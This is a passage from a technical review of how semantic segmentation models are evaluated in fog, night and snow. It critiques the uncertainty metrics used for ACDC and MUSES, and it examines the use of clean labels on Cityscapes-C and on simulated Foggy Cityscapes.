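Suppose a pedestrian in the dark covers 200 pixels, all of them difficult in class. The model labels 80 of the pixels "sidewalk" with high confidence and has low confidence in the other 120. Those 120 pixels are wild cards and cover 60 percent of the pedestrian, so the pedestrian counts as found with an IoU of 0.6, even though the model detected nobody.

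For the MUSES baselines, Brödermann and colleagues used Mask2Former with camera images only. This network proposes a set of masks, each with its own class probabilities. They summed over these masks to get the class confidence, then divided a mask's class score by the class confidence to get the object confidence. In the table, "things" are classes with countable objects and "stuff" covers all other classes.

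| Confidence maps | Things | Stuff | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 100% | 31.3 | 58.2 | 46.9 |
| Derived from the network | 30.7 | 54.3 | 44.3 |
| Oracle | 71.2 | 78.0 | 75.2 |

As on ACDC, the network's own confidence did worse than constant certainty. But the oracle's lead is much larger, at 28.3 points compared with 3.3 for DeepLabv3+ on ACDC. This is probably partly due to how hidden objects are treated. PQ counts a distant pedestrian as much as a nearby one, and the oracle gets credit for finding each object that is mostly unreadable.

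Both components of the score rise from baseline to oracle. Recognition quality, which reflects how many segments are matched, rises from 58.0 to 83.7, while segmentation quality, the average overlap of matched segments, rises less, from 78.3 to 89.7. Brödermann and colleagues see great room for improvement in the gap between baseline and oracle. A model that closed this gap would be better at indicating when it is uncertain, but it would not necessarily detect more pedestrians.

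The MUSES task shares its name with an earlier one. *Uncertainty-aware Panoptic Segmentation* (2022) introduced the earlier task, in which a model predicts classes, objects and an uncertainty for every pixel. That task has its own metrics and deals with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, whereas MUSES deals with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image.

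### Why an honest probability can lose

People usually expect confidence values to be calibrated, meaning that a model is correct on 70 percent of the pixels it labels with confidence 0.7. A calculation for a single pixel shows that AUIoU does not reward calibration.

Let s be the confidence that the model reports, q the probability that its class is right, and u the probability that the annotator marked the pixel as invalid. At thresholds below s the model keeps its class and earns credit with probability q. At thresholds above s the pixel counts as "invalid" and earns credit with probability u. With thresholds at even intervals between 0 and 1, a share s of them lies below s. Leaving false positives aside, the expected credit is

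s · q + (1 − s) · u.

This is a straight line in s, so the best value is always at one end. The model should report 1 if q is greater than u, and 0 if q is smaller.

For a pixel with q = 0.7 and u = 0.2, a model whose confidence matches its true chance of being right, 0.7, scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55. A model with a confidence of 1 scores 0.70. The Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, favors the accurate confidence instead. It squares the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so the expected penalty is 0.21 for a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 for a confidence of 1.

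Even when false positives are included, a confidence map with only two values can score at least as well as the graded map it came from, provided that its maker picks the right threshold. Any graded map has a threshold at which its UIoU peaks. If every confidence below that threshold is replaced with 0 and every other confidence with 1, the new map has the peak UIoU at every threshold above zero, so its AUIoU is practically equal to the peak. The graded map's AUIoU is the average of its UIoU curve, which can't be higher than the peak.

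Sakaridis and colleagues explain the softmax baseline's poor result on ACDC by saying that softmax is not a good proxy for confidence. They may be right, but even a perfectly calibrated network could score worse than a constant confidence of 1, because it loses a tenth of the credit whenever it labels a valid pixel correctly with confidence 0.9.

On Dark Zurich, softmax confidence raised UIoU by 2 to 3 points at the best threshold, while on ACDC it lowered the average over all thresholds. Both can be true of the same network, since UIoU can rise above its starting value at some thresholds and still average below it. A team could use ACDC's 406 public validation images to choose a threshold and then submit a confidence map of zeros and ones. The softmax baseline is therefore weak evidence about how well a network's confidence identifies invalid regions.

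### What the defenders can reply

Defenders of AUIoU can answer that it was not designed to test calibration. In 2019 Sakaridis and colleagues described their aim as confidence that is "consistent to human annotators", meaning higher in valid regions than in invalid ones. On this view, confidence expresses whether the image shows what is there, not how likely the model is to guess right.

Suppose that nineteen out of twenty black patches on the dark street from the first section contain only sidewalk. A model that labels them all "sidewalk" with confidence 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, even though its input showed nothing there. A driving system that received only the class and the 0.95 could not distinguish such a patch from a stretch of sidewalk in dull daylight. Unlike a calibration test, AUIoU penalizes this model, because the answer "invalid" always earns credit at an invalid pixel,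 while a guessed class can be wrong.

However, the incentive is weak. In this example, the guess has an expected credit of 0.95, compared with 1 for "invalid". The difference shrinks as hidden pedestrians become rarer, although missing one is just as serious.

The reply also leaves the averaging unexplained. Even if s stands for the chance that a person could read the pixel, the credit is still linear in s, so a model that puts this chance at 60 percent scores best by reporting 0 or 1 instead of 0.6. Such borderline regions exist. By the estimate in the previous section, two annotators disagreed on about one in five of the pixels that at least one of them called invalid. If the benchmark needs only a yes or no at each pixel, UIoU at a single threshold, declared in advance, would work as well and be easier to interpret.

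### Who uses these scores

The datasets appear to be more widely used than the confidence scores introduced with them. *LiDSeg*, for instance, reports plain mIoU on ACDC. AUPQ builds on AUIoU, but this is not a sign of outside adoption, because Sakaridis and Van Gool worked on both ACDC and MUSES. Researchers do not lack opportunities to use the scores, since Sakaridis and colleagues run a public evaluation server for ACDC, and the MUSES team planned a public benchmark for its confidence task, with separate tracks for camera-only and multi-sensor models.

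*U-SEG* (May 2026), a broader systematic comparison of uncertainty in segmentation, uses other measures. It scores labels with mIoU and PQ, and confidence with the area under the risk-coverage curve and expected calibration error (ECE). The risk-coverage curve tracks how the error falls as the least confident predictions are dropped. ECE groups pixels by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its pixels labeled correctly. *U-SEG* adopts ECE because it is widely used, while acknowledging its flaws.

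*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) also tests calibration and how well low confidence identifies mistakes. On images very different from the training data, better calibration was associated with significantly better detection of mistakes. This gives developers a practical reason to want calibrated probabilities, which AUIoU does not reward.

*The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (2023) scores confidence maps with ECE and several measures of how well a model detects unfamiliar objects. Unfamiliar objects are different from invalid regions, and a model can be good at detecting one but poor at detecting the other. A bear on the road may be in plain view but belong to none of the 19 classes, while a pedestrian belongs to a known class but may be standing where the image is black.

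None of these measures requires an invalid mask, so researchers can use them on many more datasets. They also keep confidence separate from mIoU. One of the challenge's measures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), would also work with the masks. It would give the probability that a model is less confident at a randomly chosen invalid pixel than at a randomly chosen valid one. A model with constant confidence would score 50 percent, and rescaling the confidence values without changing their order would not affect the score. AUROC would directly test whether confidence agrees with human visibility, without the labels' quality dominating the result. The baselines for ACDC and MUSES don't include it, and they use networks published between 2017 and 2022, so they don't show how well 2026 networks identify invalid pixels.

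## The case for clean labels: common corruptions of Cityscapes

Invalid masks take many hours of human work, and they exist only for the weather captured in ACDC and the other datasets. Researchers who corrupt Cityscapes images by computer avoid both problems by reusing the clean labels.

Most of these robustness tests use the "common corruptions" that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for ImageNet, a large set of photographs with one class label each. There are 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital). Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph yields 75 corrupted versions. Researchers call the Cityscapes version Cityscapes-C, although the exact list of corruptions differs from paper to paper.

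### A controlled experiment

The main advantage is control, since only the corruption differs between a clear image and its copy. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), a paper on segmenting remote-sensing images, argues that changes in performance on its own test are directly comparable because both versions have the same classes and reference labels. Real photographs rarely allow this. On a rainy night, darkness, reflections on the road and drops on the lens occur together, while a computer can add blur alone.

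Researchers can also raise the severity step by step. Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, blended flat random colours, one per class, into half of their training images so that networks would rely more on shapes and less on textures. They tested a network on "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on the lens. At level 1, the mildest, the network scored about the same with and without the painted training images, but at level 4 it scored almost 15 points higher with them, a benefit that testing only at level 1 would not have shown.

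Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, add that nobody can foresee every condition a car will meet, so they test object detectors on many kinds of corruption absent from the training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise discourage training on the test corruptions, since a network trained on them would look more robust than it is.

The labels cost nothing extra. Rodriguez Salgado, Shen and colleagues (2024) give this as one of their reasons for using synthetic corruptions in *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers*. The labels are also as accurate as the original Cityscapes labels, because the annotators saw the clear images and never had to guess what dark areas contained, as BDD100K's annotators did.

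### How the corruptions work

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each scaled here from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the maximum). Five representative corruptions work as follows.

*Gaussian noise* adds a random number to each pixel value. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, which gets wider as the severity rises. The results are then clipped to the range 0 to 1.

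*Defocus blur* replaces each pixel with the average of a disc of pixels around it, and the disc grows with severity. A distant pole thinner than the disc smears into its surroundings.

The *snow* corruption enlarges random specks, thins them out and smears them in one direction to look like falling flakes. It then whitens the photograph and adds the flakes. Any pixel that a flake turns pure white retains no information about the street.

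*Fog* uses a random cloud map, which the computer draws with a method called the diamond-square algorithm. It starts with values at the four corners of a square and sets the centre to their average plus a random offset. It does the same for the midpoints of the sides, then repeats the procedure on smaller and smaller squares with smaller and smaller offsets. Let h be the map's value at a pixel, between 0 and 1. If the brightest value in the photograph is 1, fog of strength c turns the pixel value I into

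I′ = (I + c · h) / (1 + c).

Nothing in this formula depends on distance. The documentation of yamle, a software package with an adapted copy of the code, lists only two settings for the function that draws the map, the map's size and a decay rate. A car 10 metres away and a car 200 metres away fade equally if the cloud is equally thick over both, whereas real fog hides the farther car first.

The formula also limits how much the fog can hide. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same h, so the difference between them shrinks by a factor of 1 + c. With c = 3, a quarter of the contrast survives everywhere, which is often enough to make out a car. Michaelis and colleagues also observe that fog changes the image as a whole but leaves its local structure unchanged.

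*Brightness* adds the same amount to the brightness of every pixel and caps the result at the maximum, so it lightens the image as overexposure does. None of the 15 corruption types makes a daytime image look like night.

Kamann and Rother thought that these corruptions lacked realism and added three of their own: a blur computed from lens designs, a lens distortion and a new kind of noise. Real cameras produce more noise in dark areas than in bright ones. To imitate this, they compute

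I′ = log₂(2^I + w · N),

where N is random with mean zero and w grows with the severity. A small disturbance w · N changes the result by about w · N / (2^I · ln 2), so a black pixel (I = 0) gets twice as much noise as a white one (I = 1). A pedestrian in a shadow would disappear sooner in this noise than one in sunlight.

### Kamann and Rother's study

Kamann and Rother ran the first broad study of this kind for semantic segmentation. They used 19 corruptions: 5 kinds of blur, 5 of noise, 4 digital effects, 4 kinds of weather and the lens distortion. Besides Cityscapes, they used PASCAL VOC 2012 and ADE20K, which contain more varied scenes. The three validation sets together contain 3,949 images, and they made up to 95 corrupted versions of each, for a total of almost 400,000 images.

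To compare networks, they adapted the error measures of Hendrycks and Dietterich. Degradation D is 1 − mIoU. The corruption degradation (CD) of a model f for a corruption c is its degradation summed over the severity levels s and divided by that of a reference model:

CD = Σₛ D(f, s, c) / Σₛ D(ref, s, c).

A CD below 100 percent means that the model does better than the reference. This partly reflects how good each model is on clean images, so Kamann and Rother also calculate a relative version (rCD), which counts only what each model loses:

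rCD = Σₛ [D(f, s, c) − D(f, clean)] / Σₛ [D(ref, s, c) − D(ref, clean)].

The reference model was DeepLabv3+ with MobileNet-V2, a small backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image). The strongest backbone for DeepLabv3+ was Xception-71. The table gives the mIoU of both on Cityscapes, in percent, and the resulting CD and rCD for Xception-71.

| Corruption | MobileNet-V2 | Xception-71 | CD | rCD |
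|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 78.6 | – | – |
| Brightness | 51.7 | 68.0 | 66% | 52% |
| Fog | 47.4 | 64.1 | 68% | 59% |
| Defocus blur | 49.0 | 60.9 | 77% | 77% |
| Snow | 13.7 | 18.8 | 94% | 103% |
| Gaussian noise (levels 1–3) | 6.4 | 14.9 | 91% | 97% |

Fog lowers Xception-71's score by 14.5 points, while snow and noise leave the model almost useless. In snow, Xception-71 scores higher than MobileNet-V2, but it also started higher and lost slightly more, so which model is more robust depends on whether we compare their scores in snow or how far those scores dropped.

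Neither measure removes the effect of unreadable pixels. Suppose two models have degradations of 20 and 30 points, which gives a CD of 67 percent. If unreadable pixels add 40 points to both, the CD becomes 60/70, or 86 percent, and the better model's advantage looks much smaller. This effect could explain the values near 100 percent for snow and noise, but so could both networks being bad at handling these corruptions.

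The study's best evidence for clean labels comes from changing one part of a network at a time. Kamann and Rother replaced a module of DeepLabv3+ with the "dense prediction cell", which an automated search had chosen for its performance on clean images. With Xception-71, the clean score rose slightly, from 78.6 to 78.8 percent, but the score under Gaussian noise fell from 14.9 to 7.3 percent. An engineer who compared only clean scores would have chosen the module that did worse under Gaussian noise. Both versions were tested on the same images and labels, so unreadable pixels can't explain why one did half as well as the other.

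### How much later networks recovered

Low scores on noise and snow suggest that the corrupted images may no longer show the street. Later results mostly refute this for noise, at least at the first three levels. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues tested SegFormer, a newer type of network, on 16 corruptions of Cityscapes. They trained it only on clean images, but disturbed its internal features by adding a scaled copy of the features' own average over the image.

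| Corruption | Xception-71 (2019) | SegFormer-B5, modified (2024) | SegFormer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 82.2 | – |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 80.8 | 1.4 |
| Fog | 64.1 | 78.1 | 4.1 |
| Defocus blur | 60.9 | 69.9 | 12.3 |
| Gaussian noise (levels 1–3) | 14.9 | 64.5 | 17.7 |
| Snow | 18.8 | 58.2 | 24.0 |
| Frost | 20.2 | 53.6 | 28.6 |

Xception-71 lost 63.7 points under Gaussian noise. Most of that loss must have come from the network's own weakness, because another network recovered about 50 points under the same kind of noise. Excluding noisy images because the networks of 2019 failed on them would have hidden a problem that turned out to be fixable.

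The last column gives a rough upper limit on how much of SegFormer's loss is due to lost information. In fog the limit is about 4 points, which agrees with the formula, since standard fog leaves some contrast everywhere and so hides very little. The objection that clean labels are impossible to predict therefore hardly applies to standard fog. But this also suggests that standard fog bears little resemblance to real fog, which made the class difficult to determine for 40.7 percent of the pixels in the foggy images of MUSES.

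The limit is 24 points for snow and almost 29 for frost. Flakes and ice crystals cover parts of the scene, so some of this loss may be unavoidable, but clean labels can't be used to measure how much. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the object was visible either, because a network can infer from context that a white patch between two stretches of road is also road.

### When the labels have to move

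Using clean labels assumes that each object is still in the same place in the corrupted image. Kamann and Rother's lens distortion moves objects, so they warped the labels too. Each pixel of the warped label map copies the class of the nearest original pixel, because blending neighbouring values, as ordinary image software does, can produce the wrong class. If road is numbered 0 and building 2, for example, their average, 1, could stand for sidewalk.

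Elastic transformations raise the same problem, because they stretch or squeeze small regions of the image. Kamann and Rother left them out, but *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* includes them among its 15 corruptions of Cityscapes, as does *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models from the same research group. Neither paper mentions warping the labels when it describes the scoring. If the labels stayed where they were, a network would lose points for tracing a shifted edge perfectly.

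Noise, blur and weather corruptions don't require moving the labels, and researchers assume that the labels still apply. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues pair the corrupted validation images with the original labels and write that a robust model should ideally perform about equally well on the clean and corrupted images. A model can do so only if the corrupted images still contain the information it needs.

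### Which severity levels count

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". Researchers disagree about how much of that range belongs in the score.

Kamann and Rother average over all five severity levels for most corruptions but over only the first three for noise, because noise lowers the scores so much. By that reasoning, they should also have left out the last two levels of snow and frost, on which Xception-71 scores only 18.8 and 20.2 percent. Even so, Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues called the rule standard practice on Cityscapes-C in 2024.

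In 2020 Kamann and colleagues replaced it with a rule about the images themselves. They excluded every noise level with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10. The ratio compares the strength of the image with the strength of the noise, presumably in decibels here, so that 10 means ten times as much signal as noise. Kamann and Rother had published these ratios for Cityscapes a year earlier:

| Noise type | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
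|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 13.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Impulse | 11.2 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Shot | 14.2 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Speckle | 17.0 | 14.5 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 5.8 |

If the ratios were the same in 2020, the new rule kept only the first level of Gaussian and impulse noise and the first two levels of shot and speckle noise. That is 6 of the 20 combinations, while the older rule kept 12.

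The ratios also show that a severity level does not mean the same thing on every dataset. With Gaussian noise, the ratio for PASCAL VOC is 7.3 at level 5. The ratio for Cityscapes is already lower than that at level 3, probably because its images are darker and the noise is equally strong in both.

Severity levels are also hard to compare across corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues measured how much each corruption changed the pixel values of PASCAL VOC images and found a weak positive correlation (0.45) between the size of the change and the share of performance that a detector kept. Impulse noise greatly harms performance although it changes few pixels, while fog does only modest harm despite changing every pixel a lot.

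*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* uses only severity level 3. It calls level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong "for the downstream task", and cites Michaelis and colleagues as having shown this. Michaelis and colleagues do plot performance by severity, but they average over all five levels and never call level 5 too strong. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also uses level 3 and ranks models by their worst score over all corruptions at that level. A worst-case score is especially sensitive to unreadable images, because a single corruption that hides the scene can determine the result.

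### Why a cut-off is a poor mask

Dropping the highest levels probably removes many unreadable pixels from the test, which is part of what an invalid mask does, but it was not designed for that purpose. These papers justify it by the scores or the amount of noise, and none says that people could no longer read the images.

A cut-off based on scores is circular because the test is meant to find where networks fail, and it removes the levels at which they fail most. An annotator draws an invalid mask by looking at the image, without knowing how any network will do on it.

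The signal-to-noise rule avoids this circularity, and it comes closest to a mask because it depends only on the images. But it accepts or rejects a whole severity level at once, although some objects in an image remain readable at much higher severities than others. Suppose a pedestrian differs from the background by 0.1 in brightness and the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging over n pixels divides the noise by √n. For a nearby pedestrian of 10,000 pixels, the noise falls to 0.002, and the pedestrian stands out clearly. For a distant one of 4 pixels, it falls only to 0.1, as large as the difference in brightness.

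The same noisy image can therefore contain a readable bus and an unreadable pedestrian. If researchers keep the image, they score the model unfairly on the pedestrian, but if they drop it, they lose a fair test on the bus. A mask would let them exclude the pedestrian and still score the bus.

Results on small objects suggest this matters for street scenes. Michaelis and colleagues found that a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, kept 60 percent of its clean performance on corrupted PASCAL VOC images but only 33 percent on Cityscapes, which they note contains many small objects. Kamann and Rother report that blur causes errors especially on distant objects, and that networks overlook people or confuse them with riders, although some of those people may have been too blurred for anyone to recognise.

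### Cityscapes-C in 2025 and 2026

Papers still widely use corrupted Cityscapes images, but they follow no single protocol. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) averages mIoU over all its corruptions and levels and divides the result by the clean mIoU. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on object detection, reports results for each of the five levels and their average. It finds that its method still outperforms a rival at level 5 for most corruptions. *CORE-MTL* (2026) trains networks to estimate depth and classes together, and reports separate results for contrast, defocus blur, fog and Gaussian noise.

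The hardest case for clean labels comes from *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026). It degrades Cityscapes images with motion blur, low light and occlusion, at three levels each. The low-light version darkens the image and adds Gaussian noise, so the result is closer to a night photograph than the standard brightness corruption is. The occlusion version blanks out a randomly placed rectangle to imitate a vehicle or pedestrian blocking the view.

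No information about the street survives inside the rectangle, so if the clean labels there still count, the network has to predict what the rectangle hides. Those labels also wouldn't match the situation the rectangle imitates, because in an ordinary street photograph the pixels of a passing truck are labeled "truck", whatever stands behind it.

Researchers seem to have assumed that people can still interpret corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that snow, blur and pixelation don't confuse human vision, and Michaelis and colleagues say the objects in a snowy example they show are "still clearly visible to a human eye". They also cite experiments by Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in which networks' accuracy fell much faster than people's as the distortion grew. Those experiments asked people to name the object in an image, which is much easier than outlining every distant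 pedestrian in a street. Neither Michaelis and colleagues nor Kamann and Rother asked anyone to label the corrupted Cityscapes images, and the later papers on Cityscapes-C compare networks with other networks.

A check would take less annotation work than it did for ACDC, because the clean labels can replace the second annotation stage. Annotators would only have to label a sample of corrupted images at each severity level, without seeing the originals, and leave blank whatever they could not identify.

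## The case for clean labels: fog simulated from depth

Real fog hides far objects first, unlike the fog in the common corruptions. A computer can imitate real fog if it has the distance to every pixel. Cityscapes provides rough distances because its images were taken in stereo, and an object's shift between the left and right images indicates its distance. In 2017 Sakaridis and colleagues used these distances to create Foggy Cityscapes.

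The case for clean labels is stronger here than with the common corruptions, because the fog's density is set in physical units and the fog hides objects in a realistic order. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) also stress the value of a controlled comparison. Their driving-simulator dataset, *FogDrive*, includes each scene in clear weather and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, with identical annotations.

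### The optical model

Fog droplets weaken the light from a distant object by scattering part of it away from the camera. They also scatter daylight towards the camera, which puts a pale veil over the object. The standard optical model, known as Koschmieder's law, combines the two effects at each pixel x:

I(x) = R(x) · t(x) + L · (1 − t(x)).

Here I is the colour in the foggy image, R the colour in the clear image, and L the atmospheric light, which is the colour of the fog itself. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. At t = 1 the pixel stays as it was, and at t = 0 it shows nothing but fog. If the fog is equally dense everywhere, then

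t(x) = exp(−β · ℓ(x)),

where ℓ is the distance to the object in metres and β, the attenuation coefficient, is the density of the fog per metre.

Visibility, or meteorological optical range, is the distance at which t falls to 0.05. Solving exp(−β · V) = 0.05 for V gives

V = ln(20) / β ≈ 2.996 / β.

Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 kilometre, so β must be at least about 0.003. Foggy Cityscapes has five fog densities, with β at 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, giving visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres.

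The model uses a single atmospheric light for the whole image. This generally works only by day, because street lamps and headlights light fog unevenly at night. Sakaridis and colleagues also concede that uniform fog density is a strong assumption, but they expect the simulated images to approximate real fog well as long as the transmission is accurate.

### From a stereo pair to a foggy image

The stereo depth in Cityscapes has large holes and severe errors, so most of the work goes into repairing it:

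1. The program calculates depth from the stereo pair and discards it wherever the matched pixels differ clearly in colour.
2. It divides the left image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour. If at least 60 percent of a patch has usable depth, it fits a flat plane to the patch. Other patches borrow the plane of a patch that is close by and similar in colour. The planes fill the holes and replace values that are more than 50 metres off.
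3. It converts depth to distance. Depth is measured straight ahead, while light from an object at the edge of the image travels a longer, diagonal path.
4. It calculates the transmission and smooths it with a filter that follows the edges in the colour image.
5. It takes the atmospheric light from a bright pixel, ideally in the sky, and blends the image.

Sakaridis and colleagues processed all of Cityscapes this way but found many of the results unconvincing. Most of the photographs show a clear sky, and the sharp shadows and strong contrast of a sunny street look wrong in fog. The program also sometimes took the atmospheric light from something other than the sky. Of the 3,475 finely labelled training and validation images, the researchers kept only the 550 with an overcast sky and correctly chosen atmospheric light, using 498 for training and 52 for validation.

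### A fading pedestrian

In a clear image, a pedestrian's coat might be 60 grey levels darker (on a scale from 0 to 255) than the wall just behind it. Simulated fog with β = 0.02, or 150 metres of visibility, adds the same amount of light to both because they are at nearly the same distance. The difference between them shrinks from 60 to 60 · t.

| Distance | Transmission | Remaining contrast |
|---|---|---|
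| 50 m | 0.37 | 22 grey levels |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 8 grey levels |
| 150 m | 0.05 | 3 grey levels |
| 200 m | 0.02 | 1 grey level |

The label is "person" in every row. Beyond about 205 metres the contrast is less than one grey level, and because ordinary image files store whole numbers, the coat and the wall often end up with the same value. In the densest version of Foggy Cityscapes, the contrast falls below one grey level at 68 metres. If the wall were much farther away than the pedestrian, the extra fog in front of it would make it paler, and the pedestrian would stand out as a dark silhouette at greater distances.

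### Noise that fades with the signal

A difference of three grey levels is hard for a person to notice, but a network works on the pixel values and can amplify it. Noise limits this amplification, and the formula handles noise differently than a real camera does.

Write a pixel of the clear photograph as R = S + n, where S is the true brightness and n is the camera's random error. The simulated pixel is then

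I = S · t + n · t + L · (1 − t).

The noise shrinks by the same factor as the signal, so the ratio of contrast to noise stays the same however dense the fog is. On a real foggy street, the light passes through the fog before it reaches the sensor, and the sensor adds its noise afterwards:

I = S · t + L · (1 − t) + n′.

The fog reduces the contrast but not the new noise n′. For a dark coat, n′ is probably larger than n at the same exposure, because fog makes the coat look brighter, and brighter light has more shot noise (random variation in the number of photons that arrive).

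The main limit in the simulated image is rounding to whole grey levels, which acts roughly like noise with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29 grey levels. If the camera's own noise is 2 grey levels in both cases, the pedestrian's contrast-to-noise ratios are as follows.

| Distance | Simulated, before rounding | Simulated, after rounding | Real camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 30 | 28 | 11 |
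| 100 m | 30 | 21 | 4.1 |
| 150 m | 30 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| 200 m | 30 | 3.8 | 0.5 |

At 150 metres, the simulated pedestrian stands out from the noise more than six times as clearly as the real one. Machines can therefore see easily through simulated fog that is hard for people, and a network that finds this pedestrian in Foggy Cityscapes might miss a real one in equally dense fog. The difference matters most for small objects and fine outlines, because averaging over many pixels reduces the noise on something as large as a truck.

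*SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this argument. Xie and colleagues stretched the contrast of a real foggy photograph and found that the noise increased with the density of the fog, as the second equation predicts. Restoring the pedestrian's original contrast at 150 metres requires multiplying by 20, which raises noise in a real photograph from 2 grey levels to 40. In a simulated image, the same step restores the original noise of 2 and adds a rounding error of about 6. Xie and colleagues also fault the standard formula for leaving out the camera's optics and sensor, and they identify shot noise as the dominant noise in foggy images.

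One simulator traces light through the fog and then models the sensor of a mobile phone. To test whether sensor noise matters, its developers trained a defogging network called AECR-Net once on images with the noise and once on images without it. They then ran an object detector on real foggy photographs defogged by each version. On Foggy Zurich, the detector's mean average precision (mAP, a standard detection score) was 71.5 percent when the network was trained with noise and 69.5 percent when it was trained without. On Seeing Through Fog, another real dataset, the scores were 55.5 and 54.7 percent. These gains are small, and they concern defogging followed by detection, so the effect on segmentation could be larger or smaller.

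The contrast that survives the fog also helps a network little unless it has learned to use it. Sakaridis and colleagues tested Dilation10, an early segmentation network, on their 52 validation images at every fog density. When trained only on clear images, the network got worse rapidly as the fog thickened. Versions fine-tuned on one density of simulated fog stayed fairly stable up to that density and declined beyond it. We would expect this if the information were still in the image, but it isn't proof, because lighter fog also hides less.

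Sakaridis and colleagues showed participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of images and asked which was more suitable for safe driving. For Foggy Cityscapes, participants preferred the untouched foggy image to the output of each of three defogging methods, which try to restore contrast. But those methods have to estimate the transmission from the image and add artefacts of their own, so a network trained on simulated fog might still recover more.

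### Training on simulated fog, testing on real fog

Sakaridis and colleagues built Foggy Cityscapes chiefly for training. They ran their main tests on Foggy Driving, a set of 101 photographs of real fog. They took 51 with a phone around Zurich and found the other 50 on the web. Only 33 have fine labels, and the rest have coarse ones. Because unlabelled pixels don't count, the scores barely measure accuracy in regions that the fog hid from the annotators.

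Dilation10 scored 34.9 percent mIoU on Foggy Driving after training on clear Cityscapes images, and 37.8 percent after fine-tuning on the 498 with simulated fog. The depth repair contributed to this gain. When the researchers filled each hole in the depth map with the nearest known depth and skipped the smoothing, the model scored only 36.2 percent.

RefineNet, a stronger network, improved from 44.3 to 46.3 percent. It reached 49.7 percent when Sakaridis and colleagues added 20,000 foggy images without fine labels. They had a network label the clear version of each image and used those labels for the foggy version. This is a good use of clean labels because a network makes fewer mistakes on clear images than on foggy ones.

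The benefit varied by class. In a separate test with an object detector, fine-tuning on light simulated fog raised average precision for cars from 30.5 to 35.3 percent but left it at 10.3 percent for people.

### Repairing the depth

The smoothing filter in Foggy Cityscapes copies colour patterns into the transmission, so a poster on a flat wall, for example, can make the fog in front of it look uneven. Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues (2019), in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, replaced the filter for a new version, Foggy Cityscapes-DBF. They smooth the transmission at each pixel by averaging over its neighbours, with more weight on those that belong to the same labelled object or have a similar colour. They use the labels because jumps in depth usually coincide with the edges of labelled objects.

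This produces cleaner edges between near and far objects. But because the ground truth now helps shape the fog, the foggy image may contain faint traces of the label outlines. These traces matter little for training, but they could make a test on these images slightly too easy.

Dai and colleagues also introduced Foggy Zurich, which has 3,808 real foggy images from Zurich and its suburbs. They labelled 40 of these, all in dense fog, and left out pixels whose class the fog made uncertain. The better filter in the corrected Foggy Cityscapes made little difference to RefineNet's scores. On the 40 labelled images, RefineNet scored 34.6 percent without fog training, 35.7 percent after training on the original version and 36.3 percent after training on the corrected one. On Foggy Driving, both versions gave 46.3 percent.

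Unlabelled images of real fog helped far more. Dai and colleagues first trained RefineNet on light simulated fog and used it to label real images with light fog. They then trained it on those images and on denser simulated fog. With further refinements, this raised the score on the 40 dense-fog images to 46.8 percent. They chose this gradual approach partly because the gap between simulated and real fog grows with density, which is also what we would expect from the noise argument.

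*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019) avoided depth estimation by adding fog to Synscapes, a set of 25,000 photorealistic computer-generated street scenes with exact depth. The table shows RefineNet's mIoU (%) on real fog after training on clear Cityscapes images and then fine-tuning on simulated fog.

| Fine-tuning images | Foggy Driving | Foggy Zurich |
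|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3 | 34.6 |
| 498 from Foggy Cityscapes | 46.1 | 36.9 |
| 24,500 from Foggy Synscapes | 48.4 | 40.3 |
| 498 from Foggy Synscapes | 48.6 | 42.7 |
| Both datasets mixed | 50.7 | 41.4 |

Since 498 images worked at least as well as 24,500, Hahner and colleagues conclude that the advantage of Foggy Synscapes lies in the quality of its fog. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because they report no fine-tuning on clear Synscapes images, and the new scenes may account for some of the gain. The fog was also lighter, with β at 0.005 for Foggy Synscapes and 0.01 for Foggy Cityscapes. Exact depth doesn't ensure the right fog colour. In cloudless scenes, the program took its atmospheric light from the blue sky and produced bluish fog.

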